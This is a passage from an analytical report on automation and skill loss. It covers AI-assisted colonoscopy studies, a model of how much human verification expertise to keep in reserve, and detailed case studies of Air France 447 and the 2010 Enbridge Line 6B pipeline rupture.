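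Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, only about a fifth fewer than before, so they were still practising without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same argument makes rapid deskilling less plausible. To explain the fall, they propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and refresher training might do little about it.

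In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described a different possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less and put the effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of work with it switched off. Replying to this and other letters, members of the Polish team called their study hypothesis-generating.

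A longer study found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years over more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved even without AI, and the rest stayed about the same. The study came from a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. Its length is still a strength, because a skill that fades through disuse should fade further over three years than over three months. In September 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* called the Polish result the closest observation to its own question, but noted that the design could not separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases. The paper proposes giving an AI tool to teams in random order and testing them repeatedly without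 it.

### How fast skills fade, and whether practice carries over

The studies of pilots and students suggest that thinking skills fade first, particularly remembering what comes next and working out what an odd reading means. They don't give a single rate of forgetting, because the students forgot much of a procedure within two weeks but had learned it in two hours, while the pilots had used their skills for years before automation took over. According to Marina Klostermann, whose research Ruhr University Bochum (2022) summarised, forgetting also depends on the complexity of the task, how people learned it, and their ability, motivation and experience. An employer therefore can't base a training schedule on an interval from one of these studies.

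There is less evidence on whether practice with some faults helps with others. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not teach pilots to deal with abnormal events in general. This fits Rasmussen's account, in which practising a known fault teaches a rule, whereas an unknown fault requires reasoning about the system. But the comparison is weak because the groups were small and the pilots themselves reported how much they had practised. Some airlines have since tried training with deliberate surprises in response to accidents such as the loss of Air France 447.

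The Bochum experiments can't settle this, because the students practised the procedure they later had to perform. Klostermann reported that people with more ability, motivation and experience were more likely to transfer what they had learned to new situations. This finding is of limited help to employers, who can change their training more easily than their staff. Simulator sessions, which the law requires for reactor operators, should preserve the responses that crews rehearse. Only a test on faults the crews have never practised would show whether the sessions also improve diagnosis more generally.

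### Workers who never learned the task

Nearly everyone in these studies had once mastered the skill being tested. Casner's pilots had all trained in manual flying, and the researchers warned that their findings might no longer hold if airlines reduced that early training. Frank and Kluge dropped 14 of their 240 students from the analysis because those students had never produced enough gas in the initial training. The Polish doctors had learned to search the bowel long before the software existed, and Okumura's study included no beginners.

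Frank and Kluge drew on a theory that learned skills stay in memory but people lose the ability to retrieve them. If the theory is right, a refresher restores access to those skills, so it can't help newcomers, who never learned them. The initial training in the Bochum experiments took four times as long as the refresher.

Missing experience is also harder to detect, because people who never had a skill show no decline in a before-and-after comparison. A hospital that trained all its new doctors with AI might be reassured if their detection rate without AI held steady from year to year, even though it had been low from the start. To find the problem, the hospital would have to compare these doctors with a fixed standard or with colleagues who had trained without AI.

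In a letter printed alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, fear that trainees will wait for the software's marks and never learn to search systematically on their own. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over a smaller distance when AI was assisting them, and they recommend regular training sessions without AI. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that evidence on less experienced doctors was still scarce. Researchers have begun experiments on the similar question of whether programmers learn less when AI helps them.

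### How much expertise to keep in reserve

An organisation that accepts some loss of skill still has to decide how much it can tolerate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, offers a way to calculate this. The paper considers staff who look for errors with the help of an automated checker that may stop working. Verification capacity is the staff's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the checker.

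The organisation first chooses what share of errors its staff must catch without the checker, and what share of sound work they may wrongly flag. In the standard model of signal detection theory, these two figures determine the sensitivity the staff need, written d′:

d′ = z(1 − false-alarm rate) + z(share of errors caught)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. The d′² values of independent sources of evidence add, so the expertise required, K, is d′² minus the d′² that people without the specialist training would score.

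Suppose a software company wants its reviewers to catch 80 per cent of serious errors while flagging no more than 10 per cent of sound changes. Then d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and d′² is about 4.51. If untrained people score 0.25, the value that Gan and Gan use in their illustration, K must be at least 4.26. Suppose also that reviewers lose 10 per cent of their expertise each month without training, and that training begun when the checker fails first helps four months later. The company has to meet its target on the day of the failure and at each of the next three monthly points. It must therefore start with:

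K = 4.26 ÷ 0.9³ = 5.84

| Months since the checker failed | Errors caught if K starts at 4.26 | Errors caught if K starts at 5.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 88% |
| 1 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 71% | 80% |

If a company's reviewers only just meet the target when the checker fails, they will miss it for the next three months, even if the company starts training them immediately. Training may restore their skill in the fourth month, but it can't undo the faulty changes they have already approved. To meet the target throughout, the company needs reviewers who can catch 88 per cent of errors when the checker fails.

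The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that reviewers learn nothing from checking by hand during the outage, although this would give them plenty of practice. Training already under way would also reduce the reserve needed. The company could also postpone risky changes or let reviewers flag more sound work. If it accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of sound changes, the required starting K would fall to about 3.54, and the reviewers who started at 4.26 would meet the target for all four months.

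Gan and Gan also show why a company may let its reserve of human skill shrink as its checker improves. A better checker catches more of the errors that skilled reviewers would have caught, so each hour of training prevents fewer errors while the checker works. They compared simulated organisations that bear the full cost of missed errors and choose how much training and practice to pay for. With the weakest of three checkers, staff and checker together caught 86.8 per cent of errors, and staff alone caught 75.0 per cent when the checker first failed. With the best, the figures were 99.3 and 21.5 per cent. The organisation with the best checker had stopped routine practice, but it retrained quickly after a failure and was within about 6 percentage points of the organisation with the weakest checker after ten periods.

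These percentages depend on invented costs and rates of forgetting. The result also assumes that people and checkers can partly replace each other, which may not hold if a good checker makes expert judgement more useful. Overall, the organisation with the best checker missed fewer errors in the long run, at 8.8 per cent compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. Its losses were concentrated in the outages, so an organisation for which a bad outage would be catastrophic has reason to set a minimum level of expertise even if this raises its average costs.

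To use the model, an organisation has to measure its staff's skill without the checker, for example by planting known errors in work that others have already verified. Small tests are too imprecise to track gradual skill loss. In the software example, a month without training lowers d′ by about 0.10, while a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates d′ with a standard error of more than 0.2. The organisation would have to pool results across reviewers or leave more time between tests.

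The reserve also helps only after staff learn that the checker has failed. Until then they keep relying on it and may approve faulty work they could have caught themselves. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the checker too, on new cases drawn from current work.

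## Air France 447: a crew that could not tell what had failed

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had only one process to supervise, and they were on board. They noticed the failure at once and had four minutes and 23 seconds to deal with it, but they never worked out what was happening. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which searchers took almost two years to recover from a depth of 3,900 metres.

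An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. On an A330, computers normally keep the pilot from reaching an angle that steep. They turn this protection off when they detect that the airspeed readings are unreliable. The readings come from the air pressure in three tubes called Pitot probes.

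### From the autopilot's disconnection to impact

The captain left the cockpit to rest at 2.02 a.m. UTC, leaving two copilots in charge. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The monitoring pilot, whose job was to check the instruments and work through procedures, was 37 and had 6,547 flying hours.

At 2:10:05, with the aircraft at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the computers removed the stall protection, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice. As the aircraft rolled to the right, the pilot moved his stick from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

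Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds," and then noted the change in flight-control protection. The crew had correctly identified part of the fault, but neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The monitoring pilot read out failure messages in no clear order. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and lost speed. After 29 seconds the left-hand airspeed display was correct again, at 223 knots. Nothing suggests that either man thought a stall was near.

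The stall warning returned 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up. Vibration, probably stall buffeting, began about two seconds later. About 15 seconds after that, all three airspeed displays showed 185 knots, so the original fault was over. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the warning, the buffeting or the stall. The monitoring pilot briefly took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once, and neither announced what he was doing.

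The captain returned after 97 seconds. Moments later, the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The pilot flying said, "I have no more displays," and told the others he had the impression of some "crazy speed". He had pulled the thrust back to idle, as a pilot might do if he believed the aircraft was going too fast.

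About 15 seconds later he pushed the nose down, and the stall warning came back. At 2:13:32 he said they were about to reach 10,000 feet, so he knew they were losing height. Both copilots then moved their sticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees up, and every valid angle-of-attack reading during the fall was above 35 degrees.

The recognition lag was a few seconds, but diagnosis failed twice. The crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and later they didn't recognise the stall.

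### Misleading cues

The stall warning stopped because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so this rule prevents false warnings, but it also silenced the warning when the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid, and the warning resumed. Anyone judging the pilot's actions by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. But the pattern wasn't consistent. The warning came back ten times in the last three minutes, and BEA linked two of those returns to nose-up inputs.

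The two brief warnings at the start may also have made the later one less credible, because they could easily have seemed false to the pilots. The angle that triggers the warning depends on Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees is enough. The blocked probes probably made the measured Mach number far too low, which raised the triggering angle to about 10 degrees and cut the warnings short when they should have continued.

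Other displays gave the pilot flying reasons to pull up. A blocked probe makes an A330-200's altimeter read about 300 feet too low, so the aircraft would have appeared to drop suddenly. The flight director disappeared and returned several times. For most of the continuous stall warning, the flight director was set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so following it once the aircraft was falling would have meant raising the nose. Nobody knows whether he followed it. Around the start of the continuous warning, an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration because the displayed speed had just jumped back to its true value.

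The A330 did not directly display angle of attack, the one quantity that would have shown the stall plainly. The pilots had to infer it from speed, pitch and rate of descent just after the speed display had failed. BEA also cites experiments in which people under heavy workload disregarded an alarm that conflicted with what they could see.

### What the crew had practised

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator, and the pilot at the controls had done so only four months before the accident. But the exercise simulated a failure just after take-off and covered the pitch and thrust settings for that phase. The stall protection kept working and no alarms went off. In the real failure, at cruising altitude, the pilots lost the protection and faced a series of alarms and messages.

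The procedure for a speed fault could leave pilots unsure which steps to follow. If the fault endangered the flight, they had to set a fixed pitch and thrust from memory, with the nose 5 degrees up at cruising altitude. Otherwise they had to look up the settings in a table. When Air France had asked about earlier incidents, Airbus had replied that pilots needed the memorised actions only when safety was at risk, and that safety was not at risk in cruise. A crew that went straight to the table got no reminder to switch off the flight director.

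The copilots did their stall training when they converted to the smaller A320. Both had flown with reduced protection to feel the buffeting, and the pilot flying had also practised responding to an approaching stall. Their records include no high-altitude exercise. The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet while training on the Airbus A300 around 1990, and had studied high-altitude flight in a 1997 simulator session, but he returned to the cockpit after the aircraft had stalled. The copilots' gap in skill looks more like missing experience than deskilling.

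### How other crews coped

The BEA compared the accident with 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time and the stall warning sounded in nine cases, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, even though one display gave invalid speeds for three minutes and 20 seconds.

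These crews were not much better at diagnosis than the crew of Air France 447. Four failed to identify the situation as unreliable airspeed, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had used the memorised actions or the written procedure. In interviews and reports covering 17 similar events, many pilots recalled thinking that the stall warning didn't make sense. The successful crews mostly held their normal attitude or descended. In BEA's simulation of Air France 447 with no stick input from the pilot flying, the aircraft gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed only slightly.

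A Brazilian crew came closer to disaster in 2003, when the probes on their A330 iced up. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. But they pushed hard forward when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. A crew could therefore survive a bad first reaction if they believed the warning.

Air France knew about the problem. Its crews had reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and a later search of flight data found six more. A notice to pilots in November 2008 said that crews had heard the stall warning but felt no approach to a stall, and it didn't repeat the procedure. A pilot reading it could reasonably have concluded that the warning was false. The airline began replacing the probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. According to AVweb, the European Aviation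 Safety Agency (EASA) had confirmed the severity of such failures but decided not to require the replacement.

### Lost skill and the other explanations

Some evidence suggests that hand-flying skills had weakened at Air France. An internal review in 2006 judged that some long-haul pilots flew poorly, and found a marked loss of general aeronautical knowledge. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying averaged one landing per 23 flight hours. But nobody had measured his skills over time, and Casner and colleagues later found that airline pilots' aircraft control held up better than their reasoning about the flight. Loss of skill across the profession also can't explain why this crew crashed when so many others survived the same fault.

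Poor crew coordination helps explain why the early climb continued. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb within seconds, but he didn't insist on a descent, and when he took control he didn't keep it. The rules required no special training for two copilots left to fly without their captain. The captain was away from the cockpit during the climb, so when he returned he had to judge the situation from displays that were largely invalid and from colleagues who didn't understand it. Better coordination might have prevented the stall, but it would not have shown the crew why the stall warning kept stopping.

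Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event. Surprise is a reaction to an event that doesn't fit what a person expects, and it can last until the person finds an explanation. Startle could account for the abrupt stick movements in the first few seconds, though the recordings provide no direct measure of it. It is a weak explanation for the rest of the four minutes. Prolonged surprise fits that period better, because new and conflicting cues kept arriving before the crew had made sense of the old ones.

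The displays mattered most after the first minute and a half, when they hid the stall from all three men. They do less to excuse the initial climb, which the monitoring pilot could see. Most plausibly, an untrained reaction at high altitude started the climb, poor coordination let it continue, and the displays then made an unfamiliar condition very hard to recognise. More hand-flying practice might have prevented the initial reaction, and practice in recognising a stall at altitude would probably have helped at every stage.

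### Practising for surprise

Most pilot training lets crews know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this matters by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency once in the familiar training form and once unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events surprised them. They knew what to do but had practised it without having to recognise when it was needed.

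A Dutch team tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft that most of them barely knew. Half knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated the same version several times. The other half knew only that something would fail, and for them the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. Both groups flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in total.

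The pilots then faced two surprises. In one, the displayed airspeed gradually fell below the true airspeed. In the other, an engine lost power and the rudder later weakened, a combination they had not practised. To land safely in that case, they had to limit power on the good engine at low speed, because thrust from only one side could overwhelm the controls.

| Result | Predictable practice | Unpredictable practice |
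|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway after the engine and rudder failures | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Throttle setting at the critical speed of 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Self-rated understanding of those failures, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Average time to identify the false airspeed | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four lost control in flight and four landed elsewhere. Even with such small groups, the difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test came soon after practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

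The false airspeed fault is closer to Air France 447, and the groups did not differ reliably in handling it. Pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average in each group. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, which they could apply to a new combination of failures, but it did not clearly make them better at diagnosing an unrelated fault.

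Regulators have since required more varied training. A 2013 rule from the United States Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in hand flying with unreliable airspeed and in recovering from full stalls and other loss of control. In 2016, European airlines had to introduce training in preventing and recovering from such upsets, and EASA's guidance covers startle and surprise. Simulators also had to improve, because manufacturers had based their models on flight tests that stopped short of a full stall. The model BEA used to simulate Air France 447 was valid only until three seconds after the continuous warning began. If an airline turns the new exercises into a routine, the two experiments suggest that its pilots would learn the manoeuvres without learning to recognise when they need them.

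## Enbridge Line 6B: a distant control room that missed a rupture for 17 hours

On the evening of Sunday 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline broke open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Its operators, in a control room in Edmonton, Alberta, learned of the break 17 hours and 19 minutes later, when a worker from a local gas and electricity company telephoned to report oil in a creek. By then they had restarted the pumps twice. About 843,444 gallons of crude oil (3.2 million litres) escaped, and 81 per cent of that entered the broken pipe during the restarts. Nobody died, but some 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost about $767 million by October 2011.

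The Edmonton staff had all night to work out what was wrong, with the line idle for most of it, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had about four minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), shows that the staff noticed the abnormal readings at once and discussed them for hours. They took 17 hours to recognize the rupture almost entirely because they misdiagnosed the problem.

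Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, ran its whole liquids network from the Edmonton room. Each 12-hour shift had 22 operators, two shift leads and one analyst. The operator of Line 6B, which runs 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, also ran three other lines. Operators controlled pumps and valves through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which displays readings from distant equipment and sends it commands. A separate computer model, the Material Balance System, compared the calculated flow in each section with the metered flow and raised an alarm if oil seemed to be missing. The analyst interpreted those alarms.

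| Shift | Line 6B operator | Leak-alarm analyst |
|---|---|---|
| A, Sunday 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | 29 years' experience, requalifying after six months' leave, with a mentor of 30 years' experience | 1.5 years in the job, no earlier work in pipeline operations |
| B, Sunday 8 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m. | 3.5 years | 2 years in the job, after 20 as an operator |
| C, from Monday 8 a.m. | 6 years | Same analyst as shift A |

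### Three shifts, one explanation

A corroded and cracked stretch of pipe broke 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall station at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The operator had just raised the pressure at a valve far downstream to slow the oil, and was switching off the pump stations one after another. The Marshall station shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost together. Within seconds the operator switched off the same station, as planned. By 6:03 he had received several more pressure alarms and a leak alarm of the highest severity.

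At 6:05 the analyst told him the cause was column separation, a gap of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipeline falls too low to keep the oil liquid, usually on high ground. It is a nuisance that operators remove by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil. The leak alarm soon cleared, as it does after any shutdown, because the oil stops flowing. The operator and his mentor told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero.

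Staff handed over to the next shift orally and kept no written record. The new operator heard about the planned restart but not about the alarms. He knew the Niles pump station, upstream of Marshall, was out of service for an inspection, so he expected a difficult start and low pressures. One of the two shift leads said nobody had told him about the shutdown, the leak alarm or the restart.

The operator started the pumps at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. The new analyst also blamed column separation. He then realised that nobody had adjusted the model for the closed valves at Niles, which gave him another reason to distrust its results. At 4:24 the pressure just past Marshall was below 1 pound per square inch. The shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping, and he started a larger pump. He told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the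 line had drained or it was leaking. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons when the operator stopped the pumps at 5:03.

At 6:35 the other shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could call it a leak, or call it column separation and try again. The analyst said the alarm was false, and the supervisor favoured trying again. The terminal operator at Sarnia later said he had told both shift leads and the analyst he was worried about a leak, and that the analyst had dismissed it. The pumps ran again from 7:20 to 7:52, and the pressure never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. Just before going home, the Line 6B operator told Sarnia that it looked like a leak.

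The third shift's operator reviewed the recorded pressures, saw the sharp drop during Sunday's shutdown, and alerted a shift lead. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line near Marshall. The manager thought this was unnecessary because he suspected a computer or instrument fault and nobody had phoned to report a leak. He approved a third start. The call about the oil came at 11:17, before anyone had begun to restart the line. Staff started closing valves around the break within a minute, and at 11:41 an employee from Enbridge's maintenance shop in Marshall confirmed the spill.

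### Why the diagnosis held

Because the pipe broke during a shutdown, the first shift could attribute everything on the screen to the shutdown itself. Shutting a line down lowers its pressure, sets off alarms and can cause column separation. If the pipe had broken during steady pumping, the same drop in pressure would have been much harder to explain.

Column separation was also familiar, and the second shift's analyst estimated that it accounted for three of the five calls he took in a typical shift. Few of the operators and shift leads had ever dealt with a rupture. They practised handling leaks about once a year on a simulator, which did not reproduce the Material Balance System's alarms, so they had learned to recognise a leak from pressure changes alone. The low-prevalence effect would lead people in this position to demand a lot of evidence before reporting a leak. Like the crew at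 Three Mile Island, the control room staff explained the readings as a condition they already knew.

The leak itself gave the analysts a reason to distrust the alarm. The model assumes the pipe is full of liquid, so its leak estimates become unreliable when there is a gap in the oil, a limitation noted in their instructions. But the model shows column separation whenever part of the pipe is empty, whether the oil has turned to vapour, drained downhill or escaped through a hole. The analysts were therefore probably right that there was a gap, but they disregarded the leak alarm because of it, even though a leak could have caused the gap.

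People then trusted the explanation more as it passed from one person to the next. According to the NTSB, the analyst became the team's informal leader. The operator had the authority to stop the line but deferred to the analyst, as did the shift leads and the supervisor. Enbridge's procedures made this more likely, because staff expected the analyst to declare each alarm "valid" or "false". The analysts' instructions did not use those words. Under them, the analyst was supposed to report that the model was unreliable and let the operator decide whether to start the line. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board (2013), also found that roles and lines of authority in the control room had been unclear.

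Operators in Edmonton were too far away to check for a rupture by smell. Residents of Marshall could smell the oil, and the first of them called 911 at 9:25 p.m., more than six hours before the first restart. Firefighters searched for a natural gas leak with detectors that would probably have registered the oil only at very close range. They didn't search along the pipeline or call Enbridge, and left at 10:54. Seven more callers reported the smell over the following hours, and dispatchers told them that the fire department had already looked into it. None of these reports reached Edmonton. The regional manager had reasoned that someone would notice a rupture and smell it. People did, but they didn't call the company. A lack of calls is good evidence against a rupture only if witnesses know whose pipeline it is. In a 2009 survey, only 23 per cent of residents near pipelines described themselves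 as very well informed about the pipelines in their community.

General experience did little to help operators recognize the rupture. The two people at the console when the pipe broke had 59 years of experience between them, while the operators who came closest to the correct diagnosis had three and a half years and six years, although the later shifts also had much more evidence. Long service had mostly given people practice with column separation, so the problem seems to have been inexperience with ruptures rather than deskilling, although the first operator had just returned from six months away.

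The NTSB did not mention the number of lines each operator ran in its findings, and there is little sign that anyone was too busy to notice the alarms. Spreading attention over four lines may have done harm less directly, by leaving operators knowing less about each one. Their displays could show ground elevation along the route, but neither of the first two shifts checked it before accepting that the oil had separated at Marshall, where the land is fairly flat.

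### Sixty to one, and the evidence against it

The first analyst's diagnosis was a reasonable guess. In the year before the accident, the control room had attributed three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation. If we assume that a rupture happens once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, the odds in favour of column separation are 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 to 1. The chance that a leak alarm was caused by a rupture is then 1 in 61, or about 1.6 per cent.

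A risk of one in 61, or 1.6 per cent, was already enough to justify sending someone to look. Enbridge's 1991 spill in Minnesota had cost a reported $7.5 million to clean up. At that risk, the expected cleanup cost of a similar spill was about $123,000, far more than the cost of a trip from the maintenance shop in Marshall. The line was idle for ten hours anyway, so an overnight check would not have delayed deliveries.

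The evidence also changed. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds of a rupture versus column separation by its likelihood ratio. The table's starting odds come from the calculation above, and its likelihood ratios are rough illustrations.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm alone | – | 60 to 1 for separation | 1.6% |
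| The trouble is on fairly flat ground | 5 | 12 to 1 for separation | 8% |
| The first restart fails to restore pressure | 50 | about 4 to 1 for rupture | 81% |
| The second restart fails in the same way | 5 | about 21 to 1 for rupture | 95% |

The location matters because column separation tends to form at high points, while a corroded pipe can break at any elevation. The next pump station was only about 30 feet higher than Marshall, and the ground between them rose by at most 100 feet. All three earlier alarms had involved column separation at a terminal much further down the line.

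The first restart was the most informative observation because it tested whether column separation was the only problem. If it was, pumping should have closed the gap and restored the pressure. The shift lead had estimated that this would take about 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for 59 minutes without success. The second restart is weaker evidence because a mistaken estimate of how much oil had drained away could have made both results misleading. Even without the flat ground as evidence, the chance of a rupture would still be about 45 per cent after the first restart and 81 per cent after the second.

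The missing oil also indicated a leak. If the pumps had delivered 396,000 gallons in the hour, about 325,000 gallons, or roughly 80 per cent, had not arrived. Enbridge's procedure required operators to treat a difference of more than 10 per cent between oil pumped in and oil received as a confirmed leak. Someone who believed that the line had drained could just about have accepted that the missing oil was refilling it, since a pipe of this size holds roughly 187,000 gallons a mile and the difference would have filled about 1.7 miles.

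The control room would have caught the rupture on Sunday evening, without any of this arithmetic, if it had followed another of the company's procedures. That procedure listed signs of a leak and required an immediate shutdown and a call to field staff if three or more appeared together. By 6:03 p.m. the operator had three of these signs: a sudden loss of pressure, a station that had shut itself down and an active leak alarm. The shutdown was already under way, but nobody called field staff.

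### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge had made the same mistake before. In March 1991 its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes, and to keep it isolated until someone had resolved the problem.

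Under the general rule, an operator who settled on a wrong explanation within ten minutes could keep pumping. Enbridge's procedure for suspected column separation applied the limit even when operators thought they knew the cause, so a crew following it did not need a correct diagnosis. If they had not closed the gap in ten minutes, they had to stop the pumps and shut the valves, and the shift lead had to have field staff check for a leak. The on-call supervisor could allow a restart only if the field staff found none.

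In May 2010 Enbridge circulated a draft procedure for starting a line with "known" column separation. Operators would first estimate how long the line would take to fill, and the ten-minute limit would begin only after that time. Staff had used the draft once, on a line they had deliberately drained into tanks, so they knew the cause. On the night of the accident, another operator showed it to the shift lead, who applied it to Line 6B. Under the draft, the start of the ten-minute limit depended on the operators' diagnosis of column separation, even though the limit was supposed to protect against a mistaken diagnosis.

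The two restarts lasted a total of 91 minutes and put 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe. If staff had followed the approved procedure, they would have stopped the first restart after ten minutes, or 66,000 gallons at 396,000 gallons an hour, and sent someone to Marshall. The second restart would probably never have happened.

Habit was another cause, besides the draft. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, because pumping for longer often did cure column separation. The NTSB compared this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, before which staff had gradually come to treat breaches of technical requirements as normal. Each harmless breach in Edmonton would have made the next one look safer. But Enbridge's managers were relying on the rule to keep any spill small. The company's emergency plan allowed the control room eight minutes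 to recognise a leak and close the valves.

### Who finds pipeline leaks first

Control rooms are often not the first to find a leak. The engineering firm Kiefner and Associates studied leak detection for the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, and delivered its final report, *Leak Detection Study*, in December 2012 (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012). Frosch (2012) reported in the *New York Times* article *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* that control rooms identified 17 per cent of leaks on lines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, 16 per cent on gas transmission lines, and less than 1 per cent on the local lines that bring gas to homes and businesses.

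Slides from a project webinar held by PHMSA (2012) break down 141 incidents on gas transmission lines between January 2010 and July 2012.

| Who identified the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local operating staff and contractors | 40 | 28% |
| Members of the public | 38 | 27% |
| Control room, including its leak-detection systems | 22 | 16% |
| The outside party that caused the accident | 15 | 11% |
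| Patrols on the ground or in the air | 12 | 9% |
| Emergency responders | 4 | 3% |
| Others | 10 | 7% |

Many leaks are too small to show up in flow and pressure readings, and a passer-by may report a larger one before the operator has finished checking an alarm, so these figures do not show that control rooms miss five ruptures in six. The share of large ruptures that control rooms detect would be more useful, and is probably higher. In a 2005 study of 13 accidents on hazardous-liquid lines, the NTSB found that control-room staff had been slow to recognise the leak in ten. But the NTSB tends to investigate serious accidents, and slow recognition makes accidents more serious, so its sample may overstate how common the problem is.

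The figures show that remote supervision of pipelines depends heavily on people who happen to be nearby. This works best in daylight, near houses, and when neighbours recognise the substance. Line 6B broke on a Sunday evening in a wetland, and most people who smelled the oil thought it was gas.

### What Enbridge and the regulators changed

Enbridge doubled its emergency simulator sessions to two a year and gave staff more training in hydraulics and column separation. It put technical specialists in the control room, introduced written records for shift changes, and barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. Analysts now had to say only whether an alarm was valid, without suggesting a cause. The company also installed more flow meters on Line 6B so the model could check shorter sections.

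Some of these changes do more to improve diagnosis than others. Stopping the analyst from naming a cause removes one source of false confidence, but the analyst still gives a verdict that others may accept without question. More training on column separation helps only if it teaches people to tell it from a rupture. The NTSB recommended that operators, analysts and shift leads train together twice a year, using the leak alarms as well as the SCADA displays, which would let operators and shift leads practise disagreeing with an analyst.

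The National Energy Board inspected the control room in August and September 2012. It reported that two Enbridge pipelines had leaked badly since Marshall, and that staff had detected both leaks in an acceptable time and shut the lines down immediately. This is encouraging, but two cases are few, and people stay alert for some time after a disaster. The regulator also suggested separate procedures for ruptures and slow leaks, and shutdown methods that cause less column separation. If column separation were less common, operators would be less likely to mistake a rupture for it.

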